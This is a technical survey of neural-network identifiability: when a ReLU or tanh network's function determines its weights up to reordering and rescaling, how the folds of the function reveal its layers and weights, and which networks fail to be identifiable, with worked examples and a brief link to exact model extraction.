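# When a ReLU Network's Function Determines Its Weights, and What That Means for Exact Model Extraction

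## When two sets of weights compute the same function

A feed-forward neural network is a function that turns one list of numbers into another through a series of layers. Each layer multiplies its input by a matrix of weights and adds a vector of biases. Every layer but the last then applies a nonlinear function, called the activation function, to each coordinate of the result. In a ReLU network, the activation function is the rectified linear unit, ReLU(u) = max(0, u), which leaves positive numbers unchanged and replaces negative ones with zero. Training a network means adjusting its weights and biases (together called its weights) until the function gives the desired outputs.

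A network's weights determine its function, but whether the function also determines the weights is a harder question. The answer matters to a company that sells access to a model but keeps the weights secret, because its customers can still observe the function one input at a time. It also matters to people who study training. Petzka, Trimmel and Sminchisescu note in *Notes on the Symmetries of 2-Layer ReLU-Networks* that common measures of how flat a network's error surface is can change while the function stays the same. Yet researchers have used these measures to explain how well a network handles new data, which depends only on the function.

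### The trivial symmetries

A ReLU network with two hidden layers computes

h(z) = W₃·ReLU(W₂·ReLU(W₁z + b₁) + b₂) + b₃,

where z is the input, the W's are weight matrices and the b's are bias vectors. Deeper networks continue the pattern. The architecture is the list of layer sizes, so (2, 3, 1) means two inputs, one hidden layer of three units and one output. A hidden unit has incoming weights (its row in the matrix before it), a bias, and outgoing weights (its column in the matrix after it). The architecture (2, 3, 1) has 13 adjustable numbers: six incoming weights, three biases, three outgoing weights and the output's bias. Each point of this 13-dimensional space yields one function, and the issue is how many points yield the same one.

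Some changes to the weights don't change the function in any ReLU network. Reordering the units of a hidden layer is an obvious case, since ReLU(x) − 4·ReLU(x−1) is the same function whichever unit comes first. A less obvious case is multiplying a unit's incoming weights and bias by a positive number λ and dividing its outgoing weights by λ, which works because λ·ReLU(u) = ReLU(λu). For example, suppose a unit has incoming weight 1, bias −2 and outgoing weight 6. With λ = 3 these become 3, −6 and 2, and 6·ReLU(x−2) = 2·ReLU(3x−6). Both sides are zero up to x = 2 and equal 18 at x = 5. A negative λ would not work, because it would switch the unit on exactly where it had been off.

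In the matrix notation of *Functional vs. Parametric Equivalence of ReLU Networks* (Phuong and Lampert, 2020), let W and b be the weights and biases leading into a hidden layer, and V the matrix leading out of it. Reordering the hidden units by a permutation matrix P replaces W with PW, b with Pb and V with VP⁻¹. Rescaling them by a diagonal matrix M with positive entries replaces W with MW, b with Mb and V with VM⁻¹. These operations are the trivial symmetries. Each hidden unit can be scaled independently by any positive factor, so infinitely many sets of weights compute any given ReLU function.

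### Identifiable weights and exact extraction

A set of weights is identifiable when any other weights that compute the same function with the same architecture differ from it only by trivial symmetries. This is a special case of the definition in Vlačić and Bölcskei (2019), *Neural Network Identifiability for a Family of Sigmoidal Nonlinearities*, where identifiability is relative to a chosen list of function-preserving changes that varies with the activation function.

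The question generously assumes that we know the architecture and the function's exact value at every point of an open set of inputs, meaning a set that contains a small ball around each of its points. The choice of set matters. For example, the unit 6·ReLU(x−2) outputs only zeros on inputs below 2, so no amount of data from there would determine its weights. With finite data, the weights can only be harder to determine. In *Local Identifiability of Deep ReLU Neural Networks*, Bona-Pellissier, Malgouyres and Bachoc ask when a finite sample is enough to determine them at least locally.

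Exact extraction means using queries to recover a network that computes the same function as the target, whether or not its weights match. Recovering the weights up to trivial symmetries achieves this, but exact extraction guarantees recovery of the weights up to those symmetries only when the target's weights are identifiable. For example, if a hidden unit's outgoing weights are all zero, its incoming weights don't affect the output, so an extractor can reproduce the function exactly without learning anything about them. Even when the weights are identifiable, that fact alone doesn't provide a method for recovering them. *Affine Symmetries and Neural Network Identifiability* (Vlačić and Bölcskei, 2020) states that it describes how networks with the same function relate to one another and gives no procedure for constructing one.

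### One hidden layer of tanh units

Robert Hecht-Nielsen posed the uniqueness question in 1990, and the early answers were mostly about tanh, a smooth S-shaped curve that rises from −1 to 1. Tanh has no rescaling symmetry like ReLU's, but it is odd, meaning that tanh(−u) = −tanh(u). Flipping the signs of a unit's bias and of all its incoming and outgoing weights therefore leaves the network's function unchanged. For tanh networks, the changes that preserve the function are these sign flips and reorderings of the units.

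Héctor Sussmann settled the case of one hidden layer and one output in 1992. In the restatement by Farrugia-Roberts (2023), in *Functional Equivalence and Path Connectivity of Reducible Hyperbolic Tangent Networks*, the network computes

f(x) = d + a₁·tanh(b₁·x + c₁) + … + aₙ·tanh(bₙ·x + cₙ),

with outgoing weights aᵢ, incoming weight vectors bᵢ and biases cᵢ. The network is reducible if at least one of these conditions holds:

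- some aᵢ is zero, so the unit contributes nothing;
- some bᵢ is zero, so the unit outputs a constant that d could absorb;
- two units have the same incoming weights and bias, so a single unit with the sum of their outgoing weights could replace them;
- two units have exactly opposite incoming weights and biases, so a single unit with the difference of their outgoing weights could replace them.

Otherwise it is irreducible. Sussmann proved that the irreducible networks are exactly the minimal ones, meaning that no network with fewer hidden units computes the same function. He also proved that two irreducible networks with the same function differ only by reorderings and sign flips. Farrugia-Roberts extends both results to networks with several outputs. The function therefore determines a network's weights, up to these changes, unless the network has more hidden units than it needs.

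An irreducible network with n hidden units has exactly 2ⁿ·n! weight settings that compute its function, because the units can be put in n! orders and there are 2ⁿ choices of sign. That is 48 settings for three units and about 3.7 billion for ten, and each is an isolated point. For reducible networks, by contrast, Farrugia-Roberts shows that a path of straight segments joins any two weight settings with the same function, and that the function stays constant along the path. If a unit has zero outgoing weight, such a path can copy another unit's incoming weights into it, transfer that unit's outgoing weight to it, and then set the other unit's incoming weights to zero. If half the units or fewer could compute the function, seven segments are always enough.

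Sussmann's theorem follows from linear independence. If two networks compute the same function, subtracting one from the other gives a sum of tanh terms and a constant, and this sum is zero for every input. Its terms must therefore cancel in matching pairs. Vlačić and Bölcskei explain why by letting the input take complex values, and the argument is easiest to follow with a single input. The function tanh(bx + c) has poles, points where it goes to infinity, which all have real part −c/b and are spaced π/|b| apart. Among units whose poles share a real part, the one with the largest |b| has the pole nearest the real line. No unit with a smaller |b| has a pole there, so only a unit with the same |b| and the same c/b, which is the same unit up to sign, can cancel it.

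Several extensions came within two years. Kůrková and Kainen (1994), in *Functionally Equivalent Feedforward Neural Networks*, characterised equivalent weights for networks with one hidden layer and a much broader choice of activation function. Petzka and colleagues report that the activation function need not be continuous, provided it is bounded and levels off at both ends. Chen, Lu and Hecht-Nielsen (1993), in *On the Geometry of Feedforward Neural Network Error Surfaces*, studied the symmetry group of tanh networks of any depth and observed that all the symmetric copies of a weight vector lie on one sphere. They showed that reorderings and sign flips generate every analytic transformation of weight space that leaves every network's function unchanged. This is weaker than uniqueness, because a particular network might still compute the same function as another that these transformations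 don't reach.

In *For Neural Networks, Function Determines Form*, Albertini and Sontag studied recurrent networks, whose units feed back into one another over time. They needed an activation function σ with enough derivatives at zero. To see why, suppose two single units agree, so that c·σ(bu) = c′·σ(b′u) for every u, and suppose σ has nonzero first and third derivatives at zero. Differentiating once at u = 0 gives cb = c′b′, and differentiating three times gives cb³ = c′b′³. If cb is not zero, then b² = b′², so (b′, c′) is either (b, c) or (−b, −c).

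### Deep tanh networks

With more layers the tanh terms sit inside one another, and linear independence no longer settles the matter directly. Fefferman and Markel, in *Recovering a Feed-Forward Net From Its Output*, proved uniqueness for any depth in 1993. In their theorem the function fixes the architecture as well, so one need not know the number of layers or their sizes beforehand. Both networks under comparison must satisfy these conditions:

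- every weight and every bias is nonzero, and the biases within a layer have distinct absolute values;
- for weights from one unit to two different units in the next layer, the ratio is never a fraction p/q with q between 1 and 100·D², where D is the size of that next layer.

For a layer of three units the second condition rules out denominators up to 900. Almost all weights satisfy all of this.

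The proof recovers the network's weights and biases from the singularities of its output. Fefferman and Markel reduce the problem to one input and one output, then analytically continue the output to complex inputs. Each first-layer unit has an evenly spaced row of poles, whose spacing and offset give its weight and bias up to sign. A second-layer unit's input is a weighted sum of first-layer outputs, so near each of these poles it goes to infinity and passes through infinitely many poles of tanh. The second layer's poles therefore accumulate around each pole of the first, the third layer's around each pole of the second, and so on.

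This gives the depth. If we start with all the singularities of the output and repeatedly keep only the points where the remaining ones accumulate, the number of rounds until nothing remains is the number of layers. The last nonempty set contains the first layer's rows of poles. To get the next layer, we magnify the area around a known pole t₀ by using 1/(t − t₀) as the variable. The poles that pile up near t₀ then spread out into nearly evenly spaced rows, and the spacing in each row gives a weight, again up to sign.

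The condition on fractions is there because a union of rows can be ambiguous. The odd integers and the even integers together make up all the integers, so their union could have come from two rows or one. Singularities can also cancel as they pass through a later layer, which is rare, but the conditions do not exclude it. Fefferman dealt with this case in the full proof, *Reconstructing a neural net from its output* (1994).

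Fefferman and Markel thought their conditions were stronger than necessary and suggested a search for minimal ones. Vlačić and Bölcskei remark that practitioners would hardly call a network generic only if it has every possible connection and no zero biases. Their 2020 paper removed these requirements for tanh networks, so connections may be missing or skip layers. It is enough that every unit has a route to the output and that no two units with the same sources have equal or exactly opposite incoming weights and biases. This brings deep tanh networks close to Sussmann's original standard, where redundancy is the only obstacle.

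This result follows from a more general principle that applies to any activation function. A network is reduced if none of its units can be removed using the activation function's symmetries. Reduced networks that compute the same function are always related by those symmetries if and only if the empty network is the only reduced network that computes the zero function. This resembles the fact from linear algebra that a linear map is one-to-one exactly when it sends only zero to zero.

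### Why the proofs stop short of ReLU

ReLU fails that test. Vlačić and Bölcskei construct a nonempty reduced ReLU network that outputs zero everywhere, and they find similar examples for other piecewise linear activation functions. ReLU fails because of the identity ReLU(u) − ReLU(−u) = u, which lets two units compute a linear function. For example, ReLU(x) − ReLU(−x) − ReLU(x+1) + ReLU(−x−1) equals −1 for every x, although no two of the four units are multiples of each other. Sussmann's theorem relies on units cancelling only in pairs, but ReLU units can cancel in larger groups, so irreducibility in his sense is not enough for ReLU.

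The complex-variable argument also fails for ReLU networks. A ReLU network with one input is piecewise linear, and each linear piece extends to the complex plane as a linear function, which has no poles. Tanh is also smooth enough that a tanh network's values on any short interval determine its values everywhere. This isn't true of ReLU networks, because a ReLU unit is zero on a half-line and can have no effect on the output over a large region of inputs.

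Rescaling can also change a ReLU network's weights without changing its function. Albertini and Sontag rely on their activation functions satisfying σ(ax) = aσ(x) near zero only if a is 0, 1 or −1. For ReLU, the equation holds for every positive a, so the weights that compute the same function form continuous families instead of 48 isolated points. These families extend to infinity, so they do not stay on a sphere.

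Uniqueness can hold for smooth approximations of an activation function but fail for the function itself, so the smooth theory may not carry over to ReLU. A 2019 paper by Vlačić and Bölcskei constructs smooth functions arbitrarily close to the clipped ReLU, ρ(u) = min(1, max(0, u)), for which uniqueness holds whenever no two units in a layer share the same incoming weights and bias. But the clipped ReLU itself satisfies ρ(u) = ½ρ(2u) + ½ρ(2u−1), so one can split a unit in two without changing the network's function, and repeat this indefinitely. The construction does not cover the ordinary ReLU, which is unbounded.

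A ReLU network's function has folds where hidden units switch on or off. Phuong and Lampert used these folds, in place of poles, to prove a uniqueness theorem for ReLU networks in which no layer is wider than the one before it.

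## How the folds of a ReLU network determine its weights

### The folds of a small network

Consider the network with architecture (2, 2, 2, 1) that computes

f(x, y) = ReLU(ReLU(x) + ReLU(y) − 1) + ReLU(ReLU(x) + 2·ReLU(y) + 1).

The first hidden layer computes ReLU(x) and ReLU(y). These units switch on at x = 0 and y = 0, so their folds are the two coordinate axes. In the second hidden layer, the unit with bias −1 switches on where ReLU(x) + ReLU(y) = 1. Where x and y are both positive, this is the segment of the line x + y = 1 from (1, 0) to (0, 1). Below the horizontal axis, ReLU(y) is zero and the equation becomes x = 1, so the fold continues straight down from (1, 0). To the left of the vertical axis, the equation becomes y = 1, so the fold continues straight left from (0, 1). The whole fold is one curve with two bends. The unit with bias 1 has no fold because it is always on.

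Suppose we can see the function but not the network. The graph of f has creases along both axes and along the curve. A first-layer unit's preactivation, the number to which it applies ReLU, is a linear function of x and y, so the unit's fold is a complete straight line. The curve must therefore come from a later layer. A second-layer unit's preactivation changes slope only where a first-layer unit switches on or off. Since the curve bends where it meets the axes, the axes must come from an earlier layer than the curve. In a network with two hidden layers, that earlier layer must be the first.

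We can also recover weights from the bends. We can write the curve's unknown preactivation as p·ReLU(x) + q·ReLU(y) − r. Its normal, the direction perpendicular to the curve, is then (p, 0) just below the horizontal axis and (p, q) just above it. The normal we observe changes from (1, 0) to (1, 1), so q = p. The vertical part of the curve lies at x = r/p = 1, so r = p. The curve therefore determines the unit's weights and bias up to a common factor.

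A fold does not show on which side its unit is on, since ReLU(x) and ReLU(−x) both switch at x = 0. For the first layer, the slopes of f settle this. Beyond the curve in the upper right quadrant f equals 2x + 3y, but across the vertical axis it becomes 3y, so the unit that depends on x must be off on the left. For the second layer, the slopes leave the matter open. Because ReLU(u) = ReLU(−u) + u, the always-on unit can absorb the difference, and f also equals

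ReLU(1 − ReLU(x) − ReLU(y)) + ReLU(2·ReLU(x) + 3·ReLU(y)).

The function f also does not determine the always-on unit's bias, because raising that bias from 1 to 2 and lowering the output's bias from 0 to −1 leaves f unchanged. This network's weights are therefore not identifiable, even though its folds reveal much about them.

### Phuong and Lampert's theorem

Phuong and Lampert turned this kind of reasoning into a theorem about networks of any depth. Let the architecture be (d₀, d₁, …, d_L), with d₀ inputs and L − 1 hidden layers, and let Z be the set of inputs on which we know the function. The theorem has these conditions:

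- no hidden layer is wider than the layer before it, so d₀ ≥ d₁ ≥ … ≥ d_{L−1};
- the last hidden layer has at least two units;
- the network has one output;
- Z is open, bounded and not empty.

For every such architecture and every such Z, there is a network that differs only by trivial symmetries from any general network of the same architecture that computes the same function on Z.

A network is general if it meets three conditions. First, no unit's preactivation may have a local maximum or minimum of exactly zero. Second, for every choice of active units, the product of the weight matrices restricted to those units must have the highest rank that the number of active units allows. Third, no linear function that one unit computes on a linear region may be a multiple of one that another unit computes. Almost all networks meet these conditions, so weights drawn at random from a distribution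 with a density meet them with probability one.

The restriction to general networks matters because coincidences can disguise the order of the layers. Grillo and Montúfar (2026), in *Most ReLU Networks Admit Identifiable Parameters*, give an example in which the same function has these two formulas, among others:

- −ReLU(ReLU(x) − ReLU(y) − 1) + ReLU(ReLU(x) − 2·ReLU(y) − 1)
- −ReLU(ReLU(y + 1) − ReLU(2y − x + 1) − 1)

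The function's creases are three rays that start at (1, 0). In the top formula, the ray along y = 0 belongs to a first-layer fold. In the bottom formula, that ray comes from the second layer, and the ray along x = 2y + 1 comes from the first. The top formula works only because its two second-layer units, which have opposite outgoing weights, both compute ReLU(ReLU(x) − 1) below the horizontal axis and so cancel exactly there.

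### From folds to layers

The proof starts from the fold-set, the set of inputs where the network's function is not differentiable. Phuong and Lampert show that if a network is general and transparent, its fold-set is exactly the set of inputs where at least one hidden unit's preactivation is zero. Transparency requires at least one unit in each layer to be on at every input. If a whole layer were off around some input, the next layer would receive only zeros, so the function would be constant there and folds from earlier layers would disappear. Generality prevents folds from cancelling each other.

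We then have to work out which layer each fold came from, which is impossible for some networks. A later unit's fold can be straight if it crosses no earlier fold inside Z, and it then looks just like a first-layer fold. When the folds seldom cross, the fold-set may contain more than d₁ straight folds, and we can't tell which of them belong to the first layer.

The dependency graph resolves this when there are enough crossings. It has an arrow from one fold to another when the second bends where it crosses the first, so in the worked example an arrow runs from each axis to the curve. (Phuong and Lampert draw the arrows between the flat pieces of folds, but the idea is the same.) An arrow always leads to a later layer. If the second fold's unit were in the same layer as the first's or an earlier one, its preactivation would be linear near the crossing, and its fold would go straight across.

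Along a chain of m arrows, the layer number therefore rises by at least m. In a network with L − 1 hidden layers, a chain of L − 2 arrows must start in the first hidden layer, because a chain starting later would need more layers than the network has. In the worked example L is 3, so any single arrow must start in the first hidden layer.

Suppose a general, transparent network has d₁ first-layer folds, each starting a chain of L − 2 arrows, and another general network of the same architecture computes the same function on Z. The other network must also be transparent, because a general, transparent network never has zero slope in all directions, while a network with a whole layer off has zero slope wherever that layer is off. The two networks therefore have the same fold-set and the same dependency graph, and the d₁ folds that start the long chains must belong to the first layer in both.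 Since the other network has only d₁ first-layer units, these folds account for all of them. Each fold determines its unit's incoming weights and bias up to a nonzero factor.

To show that these factors are positive, Phuong and Lampert compare the function's slopes on the two sides of a fold, as we did for the axes. The rows of the first weight matrix are linearly independent, so there is only one way to write the slope as a combination of them. When a unit is off, its row drops out of the combination, which shows which side it is off on. This argument doesn't work for the leaky ReLU, which multiplies negative numbers by a small constant instead of replacing them with zero. Phuong and Lampert note that almost all the rest of the proof still works there.

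After matching the first layer, we remove it and treat its outputs as the inputs of a shorter network. We repeat the argument for each following layer until only the output layer is left. The output layer is linear, so its values on an open set determine its weights and bias. This induction requires the condition on widths. If a layer of three units receives two inputs, its outputs form a surface of at most two dimensions in three-dimensional space, which contains no open set on which to repeat the argument.

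The last step is to find a network with enough long chains. Phuong and Lampert build one layer by layer, choosing each unit so that its fold crosses the folds of the previous layer in a region where the other earlier units are on. They also ensure that, at every input, at least one of the first two units in each layer is on. They require at least two units per layer because a single unit could keep its layer active only by being positive everywhere, and then it would have no fold. This step also requires Z to be bounded, but they report that a slightly different definition of transparency would make that condition unnecessary.

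### What follows from one identifiable network

The theorem guarantees that each eligible architecture has at least one network with this uniqueness property. This rules out a third symmetry that applies to every general network. Such a symmetry would have to change this network's weights while keeping them general and preserving its function, and only reordering and rescaling can do that.

The theorem does not imply that most networks are identifiable. The network in the worked example has an architecture that meets all the theorem's conditions, but its weights are not identifiable. Phuong and Lampert construct a nonempty open set of suitable networks, so randomly chosen weights have some chance of falling in it, but their proof does not estimate that chance. They suggest that typical networks may not have well-connected dependency graphs.

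For a particular network, a condition on its weights would be more useful than an existence theorem. Bona-Pellissier, Bachoc and Malgouyres (2023) give a sufficient condition in *Parameter identifiability of a deep feedforward ReLU neural network*. When it holds and two networks of the same architecture agree on a chosen set of inputs, their weights differ only by trivial symmetries, so they agree on all other inputs too. If a network that meets the condition generated the data, a learner can achieve zero expected error only by recovering that network's weights, up to trivial symmetries. Like Phuong and Lampert, Bona-Pellissier et al. identify the layers one after another from the creases. According to Grillo and Montúfar, the result concerns architectures with non-increasing widths and covers some networks that the 2020 theorem does not.

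### Layers wider than the input

The 2020 induction breaks down when hidden layers are wider than the input, as they are in many networks. In *Hidden Symmetries of ReLU Networks*, Grigsby, Lindsey and Rolnick (2023) studied networks whose hidden layers are all at least as wide as the input. They concluded that a set of weights with positive measure (a non-negligible share of weight space) has no symmetries beyond the trivial ones. They looked for networks in which the folds of any two units in adjacent layers cross, so that every fold in the dependency graph has an arrow to every fold of the next layer.

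To get these crossings, Grigsby and colleagues give each new unit positive incoming weights and a large negative bias. The outputs of a ReLU layer are never negative, so the new unit's inputs lie in the non-negative region. Its fold cuts across every ray that starts at the origin and stays in that region. The folds of the previous layer extend to infinity, so the new fold can reach all of them. They left open architectures that widen and then become narrower than the input, such as (3, 4, 2, 2, 1).

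Grillo and Montúfar raise two concerns about this result. First, the folds may cross without leaving creases in the final function. If a later layer is entirely off near a crossing, the function is flat there, and the construction does not appear to exclude this. Second, Grigsby and colleagues rely on David Rolnick and Konrad Kording's procedure for reconstructing weights from crossing folds, which establishes uniqueness only among networks whose folds cross visibly. A network without such crossings might therefore still compute the same function.

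Grillo and Montúfar therefore build visibility into their condition, which we can call the fold-crossing condition. There must be a full-dimensional polytope (a bounded region with flat sides) in the input space where both of these hold:

- every hidden unit's fold has a connected piece such that the pieces for any two units in adjacent layers cross at an angle inside the polytope;
- every part of every fold inside the polytope leaves a crease in the network's function.

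The worked example fails the condition because its always-on unit has no fold. Suppose we replace that unit's term with 2·ReLU(3 − ReLU(x) − 2·ReLU(y)). The new unit's fold crosses the axes at (3, 0) and (0, 1.5) and bends at both points. At least one second-layer unit is on at every input, and all the folds are visible. Reversing which side of the fold is on for one or both of the second-layer units would now add a non-constant term to the function, and no always-on unit is left to cancel it.

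Grillo and Montúfar prove that generic weights satisfying the condition are identifiable among generic weights. They mainly need to show that any other generic network with the same function also satisfies the condition. To do this, they determine the order of the layers from the function alone. Where one fold bends at another, either three or four creases meet. If there are four, the two that form a straight line belong to the earlier layer. If there are three, the function is constant on one side of two of them, and the remaining crease belongs to the earlier layer.

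For instance, without its always-on unit the worked example would be ReLU(ReLU(x) + ReLU(y) − 1), which is zero inside the curve. Three creases meet at (0, 1). Two are parts of the curve and border the region where the function is zero. The third is the upper part of the vertical axis, which does come from the first layer.

The folds also put a lower bound on depth. If a chain of arrows passes through all the hidden layers, any generic network that computes the same function must have at least that many hidden layers. Grillo and Montúfar conclude that, for an open set of weights, no shallower network with generic weights can compute the same function, however wide it is. This is weaker than Fefferman and Markel's result for tanh, where the function determines the whole architecture.

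### Identifiable weights in almost every architecture

Using this condition, Grillo and Montúfar prove that every architecture with at least two inputs and at least two units in each hidden layer has a nonempty open set of identifiable weights. The hidden layers can widen and narrow in any order, and there can be any number of outputs. The "most" in their title refers to architectures, and they leave open how much of the weight space the identifiable weights occupy.

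Their construction avoids the obstacle that wide layers posed in 2020. In a layer of n units, the folds are n nearly parallel hyperplanes that cut a polytope into n + 1 slabs without meeting inside it. If we choose one point on each fold, the layer sends these n points to n linearly independent points in its n-dimensional output space, and exactly one hyperplane passes through them. A unit in the next layer that uses this hyperplane has a fold through all the chosen points, so its fold crosses every fold of the current layer. The other units in the next layer use slightly shifted and tilted copies of the hyperplane.

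The construction then continues inside a single slab, where the network so far is linear. The number of points matches the dimension of the layer's output space, so the layer can be wider or narrower than the input. Grillo and Montúfar also choose the side on which each unit is active so that no layer is entirely off anywhere on the polytope.

So far, this shows uniqueness only among generic weights. They extend it to all weights by counting dimensions. The non-generic weights form a lower-dimensional set, and so do their functions. The functions from the construction form a set of full dimension, so non-generic weights cannot compute most of them. Removing the exceptions still leaves an open set of weights that are identifiable among all weights. This is stronger than the conclusion of Phuong and Lampert, who compared their network only with general ones.

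Phuong and Lampert conjectured that their theorem fails for more general architectures, and expected that if it did extend to them, the proof would need more than fold-sets. Grillo and Montúfar's theorem is evidence against this conjecture, and their proof still relies on folds, together with the size of the change in slope at each fold. The theorem does not strictly refute the conjecture, because it assumes that the functions agree on all inputs, while Phuong and Lampert assume only that they agree on a bounded set. This stronger assumption makes uniqueness easier to prove. All the crossings that the construction needs lie inside a bounded polytope, which suggests that a bounded version could be proved, but Grillo and Montúfar do not prove one.

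It is still unknown whether architectures with a one-unit hidden layer have identifiable weights. Everything after such a layer depends on a single number, so the folds of later layers cannot cross one another at an angle. Their positions still give information about the weights, but it may be impossible to tell which unit produced which fold. Grillo and Montúfar conjecture that some architectures with a layer of width one have no identifiable weights, though they call this somewhat speculative. They also conjecture that every architecture has some weights for which only finitely many others compute the same function, apart from trivial symmetries.

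## Networks whose weights the function does not determine

Nearly every architecture has an open set of identifiable weights. Outside that set, some weights are unidentifiable only because of an exact numerical coincidence, which has probability zero if we draw the weights at random. Others remain unidentifiable after any small change, so they occupy a positive volume of weight space.

### Exact cancellations

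For every x and y, ReLU(x) + ReLU(y) + ReLU(−x−y) equals ReLU(−x) + ReLU(−y) + ReLU(x+y). At (3, −1), for example, the terms of the first sum are 3, 0 and 0, and those of the second are 0, 1 and 2. This follows from the identity ReLU(−u) = ReLU(u) − u. Reversing a unit, so that it is on where it used to be off, subtracts its preactivation u from the sum. The preactivations x, y and −x−y add up to zero, so reversing all three units leaves the sum unchanged. Reordering and positive rescaling cannot reverse a unit, so this is a hidden symmetry.

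The symmetry disappears if we replace ReLU(x) with ReLU(1.01x), because the preactivations then add up to 0.01x. The units' biases don't have to cancel, because the output bias can absorb a constant. *A Complete Symmetry Classification of Shallow ReLU Networks* (Ramakrishnan, 2026) gives an example with preactivations x+y−2, −x−1 and −y−1. These add up to −4, so we can negate all three without changing the function if we also lower the output bias from −6 to −10.

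This example contradicts a lemma of Grigsby and colleagues because it meets the lemma's conditions on folds, which were supposed to rule out hidden symmetries. Ramakrishnan concludes that those conditions can at best establish local identifiability. The cancellation is exceptional, so this correction alone does not affect Grigsby and colleagues' conclusion that a positive share of weight space has only trivial symmetries. Grillo and Montúfar avoid the problem by defining generic weights to exclude such cancellations.

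For networks with one hidden layer, Ramakrishnan proves that the identity above is the only source of hidden symmetries, apart from immediate redundancies such as duplicate units. *Symmetry in Neural Network Parameter Spaces* (Zhao, Walters and Yu, 2025) summarises earlier work as showing that such networks have only trivial symmetries unless two units share a fold. That is slightly too strong, because the three units above have a nontrivial symmetry even though their folds are all different.

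Stock and Gribonval (2021), in *An Embedding of ReLU Networks and an Analysis of Their Identifiability*, establish necessary and sufficient conditions for a network with one hidden layer to be identifiable from a bounded set of inputs. They prove that the network is identifiable if it is irreducible and has no twins, which are units that share a fold. "Irreducible" must be stricter here than in Sussmann's theorem, whose conditions the three-unit example satisfies. If the inputs form a ball, we can work out the requirements directly:

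- every unit has a nonzero outgoing weight and a fold that crosses the ball;
- no two units share a fold;
- there is no group of units for which the products of outgoing and incoming weights add up to zero.

The first two requirements ensure that each crease comes from exactly one unit, and the crease then determines that unit up to rescaling and reversal. The third ensures that reversing any group of units changes the function. Two units that share a crease are a problem on a bounded set because a unit that is always active there can replace one of them. Between −1 and 1, for instance, ReLU(x) + 2·ReLU(−x) equals 3·ReLU(x) − 2·ReLU(x+1) + 2.

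If we know the function of a network with one hidden layer at every input, we can see every fold. Almost all choices of weights then meet the three requirements and are identifiable.

### Failures that survive small changes

A unit in a second hidden layer can be off at every network input because it receives the outputs of ReLU units, which are never negative. For example, it is off everywhere if its incoming weights and bias are all negative. It then stays off if we change its weights slightly, so the function does not determine them. If signs are independent and equally likely to be positive or negative, a unit with two incoming weights has this sign pattern with probability 1/8, and a unit with ten has it with probability 1/2,048.

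A unit whose incoming weights and bias are all positive is always on, like the one in the earlier two-variable example. We can raise such a unit's bias by t without changing the network's function if we lower the bias of each unit in the next layer by t times the weight connecting the two units.

Two units in adjacent layers may each be on at some inputs but never at the same input. The weight between them then has no effect, as Grigsby and colleagues explain. If the earlier unit is off, it sends zero, and if the later unit is off, it ignores what it receives. With one input x, an example is

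ReLU(ReLU(−x) − w·ReLU(x) − 1).

When x is positive, the outer unit is off for every w ≥ 0. When x is negative, ReLU(x) is zero. The network therefore computes ReLU(−x−1) for every w ≥ 0.

Grigsby and colleagues also describe a failure when a layer's outputs stay within a lower-dimensional flat set wherever a later unit is on. We can then rotate that unit's hyperplane around the flat set without changing the function. For example, ReLU(2·ReLU(x) + ReLU(x+1) − 4) and ReLU(ReLU(x) + 2·ReLU(x+1) − 5) both equal ReLU(3x−3). In both networks, the outer unit is on only for x above 1, where the inner outputs (x, x+1) lie on a line.

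A later layer can also hide an earlier fold. In ReLU(ReLU(x) − ReLU(y) − 1), the outer unit is on only where x is above 1, so the fold at x = 0 leaves no crease. We can therefore move it. For any t ≥ −1, the function equals

ReLU(ReLU(x+t) − ReLU(y) − 1 − t).

Gegenfurtner, Grillo and Montúfar (2026) show in *The Symmetries of Three-Layer ReLU Networks* that this happens whenever every second-layer unit has a positive weight from the same first-layer unit, and all its other weights and its bias are zero or negative. If the second layer has just one unit, even the direction of the hidden fold is ambiguous. For example, the function above also equals ReLU(ReLU(x−y) − ReLU(−y) − 1), where the hidden fold is the line x = y. With more second-layer units, the direction can be found from their creases, and for generic weights only the fold's position remains undetermined.

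### How often two-hidden-layer networks fail

For some architectures, the signs of the second layer's weights and biases are enough to decide whether a network is identifiable. Gegenfurtner and colleagues prove this for two hidden layers when the first has at least two units and is no wider than the input. They compare generic weights with one another and find that such weights fail to be identifiable exactly when at least one of these holds:

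- some second-layer unit has only negative incoming weights and a negative bias;
- some second-layer unit has only positive incoming weights and a positive bias;
- every second-layer unit has a positive weight from the same first-layer unit, and all the other weights into the layer and all its biases are negative.

We can use this to calculate the share of weight space that is identifiable. In the architecture (2, 2, 2, 1), the second layer has four incoming weights and two biases, which gives 64 sign patterns. In 28 of them, at least one unit's incoming weights and bias all have the same sign, and two more hide a first-layer fold. Networks with the remaining 34 patterns are identifiable, which is about 53% of networks if all signs are equally likely. The same calculation gives about 85% when both hidden layers have five units and about 99% when they have ten.

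These percentages apply to weights drawn symmetrically around zero, and training may change the balance of signs. The test applies to any generic weights, trained or not. Gegenfurtner and colleagues also give a polynomial-time algorithm that decides whether two generic networks of this type compute the same function.

### Functional dimension

The functional dimension of a network at given weights is the number of independent ways in which small changes to its weights and biases can change its function. To compute it, we choose a finite set of inputs and form a matrix with a row for each output at each input and a column for each weight or bias. Each entry is the derivative of that output with respect to that parameter. The rank of the matrix is the number of independent changes that can be made to the outputs at the chosen inputs, and the functional dimension is the largest rank that any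 finite set of inputs can produce.

Each hidden unit can be rescaled without changing the network's function, so the functional dimension is at most the number of weights and biases minus the number of hidden units. The architecture (2, 2, 2, 1) has six weights and biases leading into each hidden layer and three leading into the output, or 15 in total. It has four hidden units, so the bound is 15 − 4 = 11. Grillo and Montúfar prove that every architecture whose input and hidden layers all have width at least two has some setting of weights and biases that reaches its bound.

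Some other weights in the same architecture have a functional dimension below the maximum of 11. The two-variable example has dimension 10, because its always-on unit's bias adds one direction that has no effect on the function. If a second-layer unit were always off instead, its two incoming weights, bias and outgoing weight would all have no effect. We have already subtracted one of these four directions for rescaling, so the dimension would be three below the maximum, or 8.

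A network can have the maximum functional dimension and still have hidden symmetries. In the three-unit cancellation, the two sets of weights are far apart, and no series of small changes leads from one to the other while preserving the function. Functional dimension can reveal continuous families of equivalent weights, but not isolated equivalents like these.

### Minimal networks that are not identifiable

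Sussmann showed that redundant units are the only obstacle to uniqueness for tanh networks with one hidden layer. In ReLU networks, weights may not be identifiable even if they are minimal, meaning that no smaller network computes the same function. Identifiable weights are always minimal, because adding an idle unit to a smaller network with the same function would give another set of weights.

The two-variable example demonstrates this. The network needs all four hidden units, but it is not identifiable because the function does not determine the bias of its always-on unit. It needs both first-layer units because the function depends on more than a single linear combination of x and y. It needs both second-layer units because, with only one, every crease outside the first-layer folds would have a constant region on one side. The example's bent curve has three pieces in different directions,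 and the function varies on both sides of each, but the two straight first-layer folds can account for at most two of the pieces.

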